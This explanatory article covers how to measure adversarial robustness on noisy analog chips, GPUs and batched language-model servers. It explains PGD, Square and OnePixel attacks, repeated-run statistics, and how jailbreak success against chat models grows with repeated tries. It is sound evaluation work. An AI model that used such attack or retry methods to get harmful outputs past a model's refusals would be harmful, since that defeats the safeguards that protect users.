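# Testing adversarial robustness on non-deterministic hardware: repeated runs, variance and the number of trials

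## Why a robustness score changes when the same test is run again

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model: they slightly change each input in a test set and count how many the model still gets right. The result is usually a single percentage. On a conventional computer, a second run should return the same percentage if every random choice in the test is fixed in advance.

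A non-deterministic, or stochastic, platform can give different outputs for the same model and input, whereas a deterministic one always gives the same output. Analog chips store a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as physical quantities that fluctuate. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. A server that runs a language model may compute slightly different values for a prompt depending on which other prompts it handles at the same time. A robustness score measured on a non-deterministic platform is therefore one draw from a range of scores that the test could have produced.

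### How the attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The best-known cases are images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs. It sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers.

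The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. A classifier has a loss function, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the loss. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to make the loss grow, by repeating one step:

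x_next = Π[ x + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here x is the current image and ∇L is the gradient, which gives the loss's response to a small change in each pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, up or down, and α sets the step size. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has moved too far from the original back within the test's limit.

PGD often starts from a random point near the original image, so the attack adds randomness of its own. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The endpoints were about as far apart as randomly chosen points would be, but their losses were nearly the same. Two runs of PGD will therefore tend to produce different adversarial images of about equal strength.

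Other attacks, such as *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), use random search instead of gradients. In its most common version, Square first covers the image with faint vertical stripes in random colours. It then picks a square patch at random, shifts the patch's colours as far as the perturbation limit allows, and checks the model's score for each class. If the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, Square keeps the change; otherwise it discards the change. It repeats this with gradually smaller patches until the model misclassifies the image or the attack reaches its query limit, typically 10,000.

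*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes OnePixel, an attack that changes a single pixel by any amount. It starts with 400 random candidates, each with a position and a colour. Each round randomly combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces its parent only if it fools the model better. The attack stops after at most 100 rounds. In the paper's experiments, it fooled three networks on 22.6% to 35.2% of the images tried from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

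Gradient-free attacks are useful because some models have gradients that don't guide PGD to effective attacks, a problem known as gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a network for reading handwritten digits that was trained to resist a different kind of alteration. After PGD from a single starting point, the network still classified 79.6% of the test images correctly. With 100 starting points per image, the figure fell to 59.8%. Square, a gradient-free attack, lowered it to 16.7%. A robustness score therefore depends on the attack used, and a weak attack inflates it.

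### Two scores, two denominators

Those percentages measure robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The other common measure, attack success rate (ASR), is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack succeeds. This rate depends on which inputs the researchers count, and many leave out those that the model got wrong before the attack.

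Suppose a model classifies 880 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack then makes it misclassify 660 of those 880. The attack success rate (ASR) is 660/880, or 75%, and the robust accuracy is 220/1,000, or 22%. A more robust model has a lower ASR and a higher robust accuracy, but converting one score to the other requires the clean accuracy. In one table, Andriushchenko and colleagues use correctly classified images as the denominator for one dataset and all images for another.

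Either way, the score adds up many yes-or-no results, and noise can change a result when the model's decision is close. If a model scores an image 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and hardware noise moves each score by a few hundredths, the label will vary from pass to pass. Most clean images aren't this close to the decision boundary, but adversarial images often are, particularly if the attack stops at its first success, as Square does, and leaves the image barely across it. Hardware noise should therefore disturb a robustness score more than clean accuracy, though how much more depends on the attack.

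### Ten runs of one test

A configuration is one combination of model, hardware, settings and defence whose robustness someone wants to measure. A run is one complete pass of the test set through it. Take an invented configuration on an analog chip, and suppose that ten runs give these robust accuracies, in percent:

61.2, 62.8, 61.9, 62.4, 60.9, 62.1, 63.0, 61.6, 62.5, 61.6

The mean is 62.0, and the scores range from 60.9 to 63.0, a spread of 2.1 points. A team that ran the test once could have honestly published either the lowest or the highest score.

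The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fall from the mean. The squared differences between each score and the mean add up to 4.24, and dividing by nine and taking the square root gives 0.69 points. The divisor is one less than the number of runs because, as *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* explains, the mean comes from the same data, so the tenth score can be worked out from the mean and the other nine. For repeated runs of one configuration, this standard deviation is the run-to-run spread.

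The standard error measures how precisely the ten runs estimate the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so here it is 0.69/√10, or 0.22 points. Forty runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.11, but the standard deviation would stay near 0.69 because the variation between runs is a property of the configuration and does not depend on how many runs the testers do.

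A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true long-run mean. For ten scores, the usual 95% interval extends 2.262 standard errors either side of the measured mean, a multiplier found in standard tables such as the one Oregon State University publishes. Here that gives 61.5 to 62.5. If someone repeated the whole ten-run experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true long-run mean, provided the runs are independent and the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The interval reflects only what varied between the runs, so if all ten used the same images on the same chip, it does not show how the score would change with other images or chips.

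Error bars cause a lot of confusion because authors draw all of these quantities the same way. The ten scores above could be reported as "62.0 ± 0.7" with the standard deviation or "62.0 ± 0.2" with the standard error. The confidence level of an interval one standard error either side of the mean also depends on the number of observations. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, it is 68% in large samples but only 58% with three observations.

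### Reproducing the number, or reproducing the distribution

A result can be reproducible in two senses. Bit-for-bit reproducibility means that a second run returns output identical to the last binary digit. Statistical reproducibility means that a second set of runs gives scores from the same distribution, so that the mean and the spread agree with the first set to within their uncertainty. A chip whose weights fluctuate can provide only statistical reproducibility, and only if the original testers made enough runs to describe a distribution and published more than the best run.

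Runs can also agree bit for bit and still give a score that depends on chance. A random attack on a deterministic computer repeats exactly if the tester fixes the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, but a different seed may give a different score. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the Square attack with ten seeds on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Against one kind of alteration, robust accuracy averaged 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, or one image. Against another, it averaged 16.0% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, or 14 images. The network was the same in both cases and the hardware played no part, so the tests differed in how much the attack depended on chance. On a noisy chip, any variation from the hardware adds to this.

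### The IBM experiment

*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, preprint 2024; *Nature Communications*, February 2025) tests a conjecture that the randomness of analog hardware protects a model against attack. The study is a good example because the IBM Research team attacked a real analog chip and repeated their measurements.

Analog in-memory computing (AIMC) stores weights as electrical conductances and multiplies them by the input where they are stored, which saves the time and energy that a conventional processor needs to move weights in and out of memory. Voltages represent the input, each device passes a current proportional to its conductance, and the currents add up along shared wires. IBM's chip uses phase-change memory, a material that can switch between a disordered and a crystalline state. *The Role of Phase-Change Memory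 in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing* describes how the material can also settle at levels in between, which lets a device hold an analog value. The conductances never exactly match their target values, and they keep fluctuating after they are set.

The chip has 64 cores and room for about 4.2 million weights. Lammie and colleagues used it to run ResNet9S, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images. They compared five platforms:

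| Platform | Treated as deterministic? | Where the team generated the attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network in floating-point software | Yes | Same platform | 88.42% |
| Network retrained with added noise, in the same software | Yes | Same platform | 87.80% |
| Simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights | Yes | Same platform | 86.56% |
| Software model of the analog chip | No | Same platform | 84.85% |
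| The analog chip | No | The software model of the chip | 84.31% |

The retraining in the second row makes the network more tolerant of imprecise weights, and the three platforms below it start from the retrained network. Unlike the other rows, the last row uses attacks generated on a simulation of the chip. Lammie and colleagues also ran hardware-in-the-loop attacks, which an attacker builds by querying or measuring the physical device. Those are slow, so the team restricted them to PGD and OnePixel on 1,000 of the test images.

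In the main comparison, the team used PGD, Square and OnePixel, varying the number of iterations and the permitted size of the change for each attack. They set upper limits by inspecting the altered images, so that a person would still give each one its original label. They reported the attack success rate (ASR) only over images that the platform classified correctly when clean, and on a noisy chip that group can change from pass to pass. If an attack had an ASR of 50% on both the original network and the chip, their robust accuracies would be 44.2% and 42.2% respectively, because their clean accuracies differ.

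Lammie and colleagues repeated each evaluation ten times on the two non-deterministic platforms and reported the mean and standard deviation. These are the right numbers for showing how much the score varies, and dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives the standard error. They did not repeat evaluations on the three deterministic platforms. The hardware did not require it, but the Square and OnePixel attacks make random choices on any platform, so a different seed could have changed those scores too.

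We need repeats like these to answer three questions, one of which is how much the scores vary. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since another ten would give a somewhat different standard deviation.

A difference between two runs on the chip could come from fluctuations during operation, from a slow change in the conductances since programming, or from random choices in the attack if the testers generate it again for each run. Errors made while writing the weights would add to the difference only if someone reprogrammed the chip between runs, and Lammie and colleagues don't say whether they did.

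The last is whether the spread could reverse a comparison. In the table, the chip and its software model differ by about half a point of clean accuracy, but each has only one figure and no spread, so a reader can't tell whether a second measurement would show the same gap. The ten invented scores have a mean of 62.0%. A deterministic rival that scores 62.3% is better on average, but four of the ten runs score above 62.3%, and a tester who had made only one of those four would have picked the wrong winner.

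## Find out where the platform's variation comes from

A tester needs to know what makes the scores differ before deciding how to repeat the test. Running the test twice reveals noise that changes on every pass. An error made while writing the weights to a chip stays the same in every later run, so ten runs can agree closely and all be off by the same amount. Both problems also occur, in different forms, on graphics processors (GPUs) and language-model servers.

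### Errors in an analog chip

On an ideal analog in-memory computing (AIMC) chip, the current y on each wire would be the sum of g · v over all the devices on that wire, where g is a device's conductance and v is its input voltage. On a real chip it is closer to

y = Σ (g + a + b) · v + e

where a is the device's programming error, b is its fluctuation at the moment of reading, and e is noise that enters after the currents have combined.

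Programming noise is the gap between a device's conductance and its target. It is non-recurrent, which means every later pass has the same error until someone reprograms the chip.

Read noise (b) is recurrent, meaning it differs between passes. Part of it is 1/f noise, a fluctuation in conductance in which slow changes are larger than fast ones. The rest is random telegraph noise, in which the conductance jumps between a few levels. Because 1/f noise is slow, two passes a second apart share more of their error than two passes an hour apart, so back-to-back runs are not fully independent.

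Output noise (e) comes from the amplifiers and other circuits at the end of each wire. In their software model of the IBM chip, Lammie and colleagues represent it by adding a random amount to each wire's total, with a fixed typical size. The same term covers small effects such as the voltage lost along the wires. That loss depends on the currents, so much of it should repeat when the same input is run again. Treating it as random is therefore an approximation.

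Converters at one end of the wires turn digital numbers into voltages, and converters at the other end turn currents back into digital numbers. In the IBM model they work at 8 bits, so they round every value to one of 256 levels. This quantization error adds no variation by itself, because the same value always rounds to the same level. But if other noise pushes a value back and forth across the boundary between two levels, the converter turns a tiny fluctuation into a full step.

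| Source | Does it change between passes? | Does its effect depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming noise | No, only when someone reprograms the chip | Yes |
| Read noise | Yes | Yes |
| Output noise | Yes | No, in the IBM model |
| Converter quantization | No | Yes |

Lammie and colleagues label read noise input-independent in a diagram but treat noise on the weights as input-dependent in their simulations. Both descriptions fit the formula, because a device fluctuates by the same amount for every input, but the chip multiplies that fluctuation by the input voltage. A fluctuation of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the output when the input is 1, and 0.1 when the input is 5.

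Other chips have similar problems. Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells*, looked for ways to reduce low-frequency noise, cell-to-cell variation and drift (the slow change in conductance after programming) in cells from STMicroelectronics. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, include temperature in their noise simulator, so a tester should log the chip's temperature too.

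### A simulation with 1,000 repetitions

Lammie and colleagues studied these sources separately by giving each version of their software model a single random source, either on the weights or at the output. They drew the noise once in the non-recurrent versions and again for every mini-batch (the group of images that the model processes together) in the recurrent ones. They adjusted the size of the noise until average accuracy fell 5 or 10 points below that of the original network, and measured accuracy 1,000 times in each case.

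Average accuracy was almost the same whether the noise was drawn once (non-recurrent) or repeatedly (recurrent). Weight noise lowered average accuracy by 5 points at a standard deviation of 0.123 when non-recurrent and 0.125 when recurrent. For output noise, the standard deviations were 0.389 and 0.410. But the 1,000 accuracies varied more when the noise was non-recurrent.

For example, suppose that one draw of the noise typically raises or lowers accuracy by 1 point. If a single draw applies to the whole test set, the run's score moves by about 1 point. If the model draws new noise for each of 100 equal mini-batches, the lucky and unlucky draws largely cancel, and the score moves by only about 1/√100, or 0.1 points. The average over many runs is the same in both cases because the noise affecting each image has the same range.

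Ten runs on a physical chip that has been programmed only once can show a small spread and miss the larger variation that reprogramming would reveal. The simulation draws recurrent noise independently for each mini-batch, so it leaves out the slow fluctuations of real 1/f noise, which would average out less completely within a run.

The team also attacked the four versions with PGD, with ten repetitions each, at the noise levels that lowered accuracy by 5 points. Recurrence again made no clear difference to the attack success rate, but output noise protected the network better than weight noise did. Lammie and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on whether the noise is input-dependent, and that the noise's location has a negligible influence. But all of the weight noise in their experiment was input-dependent and none of the output noise was, so either property could explain the result.

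### Why the order of addition matters on a GPU

GPUs are digital and have no fluctuating weights. Their results can still vary because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits, which makes the total of a sum depend on the order of addition. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in FP16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number:

- (65,504 + −65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
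- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 + −65,504 = 0

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65,503. FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

Most differences are far smaller. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) added up a million random 64-bit numbers, then shuffled them and added them again. The totals differed by less than one part in a trillion. Language models usually work with 16-bit numbers, which have much larger rounding errors.

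The order of addition can change between runs because a GPU divides a long sum among many cores. One way to combine their results is atomic addition, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The hardware ensures that no part is lost, but the order depends on which core finishes first. The alternative is to combine the parts in a fixed order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran a parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor, where the same problem occurs, and got five different totals. A version with a fixed order gave the same total all ten times.

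They also checked the common assumption that these errors follow a bell-shaped distribution. It held when the GPU used atomic addition only to combine partial sums, but failed on an NVIDIA V100 when the GPU used atomic addition for every number. A tester should therefore measure this variation rather than assume its shape.

A language model's forward pass (the calculation that leads from the prompt to the output) typically contains no atomic additions, according to Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. As a demonstration, the post includes a short program that repeats one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits every time.

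In the backward pass, which computes gradients, fast software for one of the steps does use atomic additions. PGD needs gradients, so an attack on a language model may produce slightly different adversarial examples on each run even if the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

### How other people's prompts change the arithmetic

The outputs of language-model servers vary even without atomic additions, because the servers process prompts from several people together in a batch. Suppose a GPU has eight cores. If eight prompts arrive together, each core can add up all the numbers for one prompt from start to finish. If only one prompt arrives, the software splits its sum into eight parts so that seven cores don't sit idle, then combines the parts at the end. Both methods are repeatable, but they add the numbers in different orders and can give slightly different totals.

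A prompt's result therefore depends on how busy the server is, which the sender can't see or control. The software lacks batch invariance, the property that an input's numerical result doesn't depend on the other inputs processed with it. Servers that run on ordinary processors have the same problem.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The lab used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so removes all deliberate randomness. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time.

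The server returned 1,000 completions, of which 80 were distinct, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once two completions differ by a token, the model is continuing from different text, so they tend to stay different.

The lab then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, with batch-invariant versions. These add up a prompt's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, in the attention step, which draws on the text so far, standard software might split 1,000 stored entries into four groups of 250 on one occasion and a different number of groups on another. The new version always uses groups of 256, which here means three full groups and one of 232. With these kernels,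 all 1,000 completions were identical.

The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and fairly long answers, and it counts differences in wording. A robustness test usually reduces each answer to success or failure, and all 80 completions might get the same verdict. Short answers also give two runs fewer chances to diverge.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for the SGLang server software, also names varying batch size as the largest source of variation. Yuan, Li and colleagues' *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can alter greedy outputs too. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a rounding difference in an early token can change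 the rest of the chain.

### Which outputs change

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other prompts in batches of 2 to 16, on four kinds of GPU. Most probabilities hardly changed. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and much larger for those between about 0.2 and 0.8.

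This follows from the way a model computes probabilities. It first gives each token a raw score, or logit, and Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at every level of probability. If there are only two possible tokens, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

where d is its lead over the other in logits. An increase of 0.1 in d moves a probability of 0.500 to 0.525, but it moves 0.990 only to 0.991. Batching, like noise on an analog chip, should therefore disturb adversarial examples more than clean inputs.

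The variation grew with batch size but was similar across the GPUs and across versions of one model that ranged from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues suggest that testers could estimate a model's sensitivity from the probabilities in a single run. Testers could then find the inputs that most need repeating with little computation, though the estimate can't show how often the verdicts on those inputs change.

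The output of image generators can change much more visibly. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six models with fixed prompts and random seeds. They generated each image twice alone and twice in an identical batch. Exact repeats always gave identical pixels, but batching changed nearly every image. With Emu3.5, none of 100 batched images matched the version generated alone. Most were different but equally good pictures. In one case, a model drew a scoreboard correctly when the image was generated alone but got the digits wrong in a batch.

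The effect of batching also depended on numerical precision. HiDream-O1 produced identical images alone and in batches in a 16-bit format, but every image changed in FP8, an 8-bit format. This may be because FP8 software can choose a single rounding scale for the whole batch, so that a large value in one request changes how coarsely the computer rounds the others. In another model, Qwen-Image, Conde and colleagues found such a shared scale at the first point where the FP8 calculations diverged. Correcting it reduced the differences but did not remove them.

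### Moving to a different GPU

Two types of GPU can return different results for the same calculation, even if each returns the same result on every run. Badash and colleagues give a small calculation whose exact answer is 0.002. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020, and an NVIDIA L40S returns 0.

To learn how such differences arise, Badash and colleagues fed specially chosen numbers to the circuits that multiply matrices. For FP16 numbers, the A100's generation adds the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight. The following generation adds all sixteen at once. The order never changed from run to run. Using these rules, they wrote a program for an ordinary processor that matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random matrix multiplications. The program doesn't yet cover attention or convolution (the main operation in many image classifiers), so it can't reproduce a whole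 model's computation.

Repeated runs on one device never reveal these differences, just as they never reveal programming noise on an analog chip. When Conde and colleagues ran the image generator Janus-Pro on two types of GPU, none of 100 images matched, and the images differed about as much as batched images did from images generated one at a time. For Qwen-Image, changing the GPU had a smaller effect than batching.

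Software settings that force deterministic operations don't remove all variation between types of GPU. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, and the results still differed. Rounding to fewer digits can remove small differences, but it enlarges them when two nearly equal totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

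### A diagnostic procedure

A tester can find out which of these sources affect a platform by sending it the same clean input many times and changing one condition at a time. Using a clean input keeps the attack's own randomness out of the measurement.

1. Save the input exactly as the model receives it. Turn off deliberate randomness by using greedy decoding or a fixed seed. Record the raw scores as well as the final answer.
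2. Send the input alone 50 times. If the scores differ on a GPU, switch on the software's deterministic settings and try again. If the variation disappears, atomic additions are the likely cause.
3. On an analog chip, repeat the measurement with every input voltage at zero. The chip then multiplies all weight errors by zero, so any remaining variation is output noise.
4. Put the input in a batch and run that exact batch several times. Compare the results with each other and with those from step 2.
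5. Change the size of the batch, and then change the other inputs while keeping the size the same.
6. Reprogram the analog chip, or move the model to another GPU of the same type and then to one of a different type.
7. Repeat the steps that mattered with a saved adversarial example.

Step 4 follows Conde and colleagues' design. If repeats of the same batch agree with each other but differ from the result of running the input alone, the platform has no random noise under those conditions, and the batch is changing the arithmetic. If the repeats disagree, something else is varying. Step 5 separates the effect of batch size from that of batch contents. In tests on Janus-Pro, changing the other prompts in a batch of eight made no difference, but a shared FP8 scale could make the contents matter.

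On an analog chip, step 6 needs a comparison because drift and slow read noise shift the average of 50 readings slightly over time, even without reprogramming. The tester should therefore take one pair of reading sets without reprogramming in between and another pair with reprogramming in between, leaving the same amount of time between the sets in each pair. Programming noise will make the average shift more in the second pair.

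The raw scores matter because final answers can hide variation. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 requests took the less common branch at token 103. If each request independently had that chance, a set of 50 requests would contain no examples of that branch about two times in three. The probabilities would probably still have varied in all 50 requests.

Changing one factor at a time can also miss effects that appear only when factors are combined. A tester who checked HiDream-O1 only in the 16-bit format would conclude that batching was harmless, which is false for FP8. Any change in precision, software version or GPU type is a reason to repeat the batch test.

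### What a tester can switch off, and the cost

| Source | How to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Greedy decoding | No loss of speed |
| Atomic additions | Operations with a fixed order | Negligible for most operations, but larger for some gradients |
| Changes in batch size | Batch-invariant kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 in Thinking Machines Lab's test |
| Changes in batch size | One request at a time | The server handles far fewer requests |
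| Differences between GPU types | A single type of GPU | Less choice of hardware |
| Read and output noise | Simulation without noise | The result no longer describes the chip |

The speed test in the third row ran 1,000 requests through a smaller Qwen model on one GPU. The lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut this to 42, still about 60% longer than the standard software took. The lab had not optimized the code much, so these times probably overstate the slowdown for a mature system. For gradients, the lab gives the example of a widely used attention program that avoids atomic additions by doing 40% more arithmetic in the backward pass.

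Programming noise isn't in the table because no setting removes it. A tester can hold it constant by not reprogramming the chip, but the scores then apply only to that one programming.

Removing variation makes faults easier to find. It also makes comparisons cleaner, because any change in the output must come from the change under test. But the resulting score may not describe the system people use. If a company tests a model one prompt at a time and then serves it in batches, the test will give the same answers every day, but some users will get different ones, perhaps including answers to harmful requests that the model refused in the test. In the Feynman experiment, even the most common completion made up less than 8% of the server's responses.

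The mismatch disappears if the company also uses batch-invariant kernels in its public service, with the same type of GPU and the same precision. If it decides that these kernels are too slow, the tester has to run the robustness test with the ordinary kernels and realistic traffic, and measure the variation that comes with them.

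## Decide what the repeated runs should estimate

If a tester leaves a platform's noise in place, an attacked input may fool the model on one pass and not on the next. The per-input failure probability p_i is the chance that attacked input i, held fixed, fools the model on a fresh pass. It is always 0 or 1 on a deterministic platform but can also fall in between on a noisy one. A stronger attack, such as one that averages its gradients over several noisy passes, can raise p_i. The tester has to choose how to combine these probabilities into one score, and that choice can change which of two configurations looks more robust.

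### Four quantities and where each one fits

| Quantity | Formula | Value as k becomes very large |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | mean(p_i) | Unchanged |
| At-least-once rate | mean(1 − (1 − p_i)^k) | Share of inputs that can fail at all |
| Every-time rate | mean(p_i^k) | Share of inputs that always fail |
| Majority-vote rate | mean(V_k(p_i)) | Share of inputs that fail more often than not |

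Here "mean" is the average over all attacked inputs, and k is the number of passes for each input. An input survives one pass with probability 1 − p_i and k passes with probability (1 − p_i)^k, and in every other case it fails at least once. For a vote among an odd number of passes, the chance that most of them fail is

V_k(p) = Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over j from (k+1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick which j of the k passes fail. This treats all wrong answers as votes for the same label. If there are ten classes, the wrong votes can split and let the correct label win with less than half of the total, so the true failure rate may be lower.

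The average failure rate suits cases where the attacker gets one try, such as when someone deposits an altered cheque that a bank scans once. It also gives the number of failures to expect across many attacked inputs. At a rate of 5%, a million attacked inputs will cause about 50,000 failures.

The at-least-once rate fits an attacker who can try again. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this threat the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker resubmits the same input without improving it and needs to see only the final label. This is realistic when each try takes little effort and carries little risk, as when someone repeatedly uploads a banned image to a website until the filter lets it through.

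The every-time rate fits an attack that has to keep working, such as an altered photograph that must pass an identity check on ten mornings. It also fits a system that runs each input k times and rejects the input unless all k answers agree. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) calls this rule "match all" and considers it too strict even for ordinary inputs. If a model classifies a clean image correctly on 90% of passes, ten passes will all be correct only about 35% of the time.

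The majority-vote rate fits a system that runs each input several times and returns the most common answer.

### When passes are not independent

The three formulas that contain k assume that an input has the same p_i on every pass and that passes are independent. Drift violates the first assumption by changing p_i over time, and slow read noise violates the second by making the results of neighbouring passes correlated.

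Suppose an input fails on 30% of passes overall. If the passes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, and the chance of ten failures is less than one in 100,000. If the noise changes so slowly that ten back-to-back passes always agree, both chances are 30%, and so is the chance of losing a majority vote. The average failure rate is 30% in either case.

A tester can check the assumption by running the passes at the same intervals as the attacker or the deployed system would, then counting how many inputs fail at least once. A count well below the formula's prediction suggests that the passes share noise, in which case the count is a better estimate than the formula.

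On an analog chip, p_i also depends on the errors made when the weights were written. These errors differ from chip to chip, so an attacker with access to many chips may find one on which an input fails, even if that input never fails on the tester's chip.

### How the ranking can reverse

In a hypothetical configuration A, 20% of the attacked inputs fail on every pass and the rest never fail. In a second, B, each attacked input fails on 5% of passes.

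| Quantity | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 20% | 5% |
| At least one failure in 5 tries | 20% | 23% |
| At least one failure in 10 tries | 20% | 40% |
| Failure in all 10 tries | 20% | Practically 0 |
| Failure of a majority vote over 11 passes | 20% | About 0.0006% |

B is more robust if the attacker gets one try, and voting makes it almost perfect. A is more robust if the attacker gets five or more tries. After 100 tries, B has failed at least once on more than 99% of inputs, while A still fails on 20%.

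Testers can't calculate these quantities from run scores alone, so they need to save the result for each input in each run. For a configuration with an average failure rate of 5%, the at-least-once rate over ten tries can range from 5%, if the same inputs fail every time, to about 40%, if every input is equally likely to fail on each try.

Benchmarks of how reliably language models complete tasks show the same effect, although they count successes. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of single attempts. When a task counted only if all eight attempts passed, GLM-5.2 scored 16% and Kimi K3 scored 0%. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, Kimi K3 completed 94% of tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but only 18% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share completed all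 20 times, at 48%.

The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of tries increases. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that one had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one by 15 tries. They attribute such reversals to how success probabilities vary among the harmful requests. Extra tries add little if many requests have a success probability very close to zero.

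Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observed this variation directly in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, collecting 49 responses to each request under each setting. The settings included temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the at-least-once rate rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. The models had therefore shifted from something like A towards something like B.

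### From counts to estimates

Testers have to estimate p_i from repeated passes. If an input fails on 3 of 10 passes, the obvious estimate of p_i is 0.3. Squaring this gives 0.09 as the estimated chance of two failures in a row. Estimates made this way are too high on average, because random errors in the estimate of p_i don't cancel once it is squared.

Counting pairs avoids the problem. Ten passes form 45 possible pairs, and in 3 of those both passes failed, which gives 3/45, or 0.067. In general, if an input fails c times in m passes, the estimates are:

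- failure in all k tries: C(c, k) / C(m, k)
- at least one failure in k tries: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

The tester calculates these for each input and then averages them. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses the all-k formula to estimate repeated success from eight attempts at each task. It states that the attempts must be independent and come from the same fixed set-up. The formulas work only when k is no larger than m, so ten runs can't directly estimate the risk from an attacker who makes 1,000 tries. Even within that limit, ten passes leave a lot of uncertainty about any single input. The number of inputs matters as well as the number of runs.

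### What a majority vote does

Majority voting moves each input's failure probability away from one half. With a vote over 11 independent passes, an input with p = 0.3 fails about 8% of the time, and one with p = 0.7 fails about 92% of the time.

Whether a vote helps therefore depends on how many inputs lie on each side of 0.5. Suppose 40% of attacked inputs have p = 0.3 and 60% have p = 0.7. The average failure rate is 54% with one pass and about 58% with an 11-pass vote, so the extra passes make this configuration less robust.

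Voting over repeated runs usually helps on clean inputs. *Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018) proposes it because the correct label tends to come up most often over several noisy passes, and reports higher accuracy on handwritten digits. Each additional pass takes time and energy. *ASiM* (2024), a study of analog chips that compute inside conventional memory, reduces this overhead by repeating and voting on only the steps that handle the most significant bits, 6 of 64 in one example. The typical size of the random noise then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of repeats. Voting does not correct systematic errors, such as programming errors.

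Gao and colleagues discuss how many passes a majority vote needs when a defence deliberately transforms each input at random. One pass is enough if the range of possible transformations is small. A defence that crops images at random uses 30 passes, and defences with more randomness use 500 or more. These numbers are a guide for hardware only if its noise affects the answers to a similar degree. For an attacked input with p = 0.45, the majority vote is wrong about 29% of the time with 31 passes and about 1% of the time with 501.

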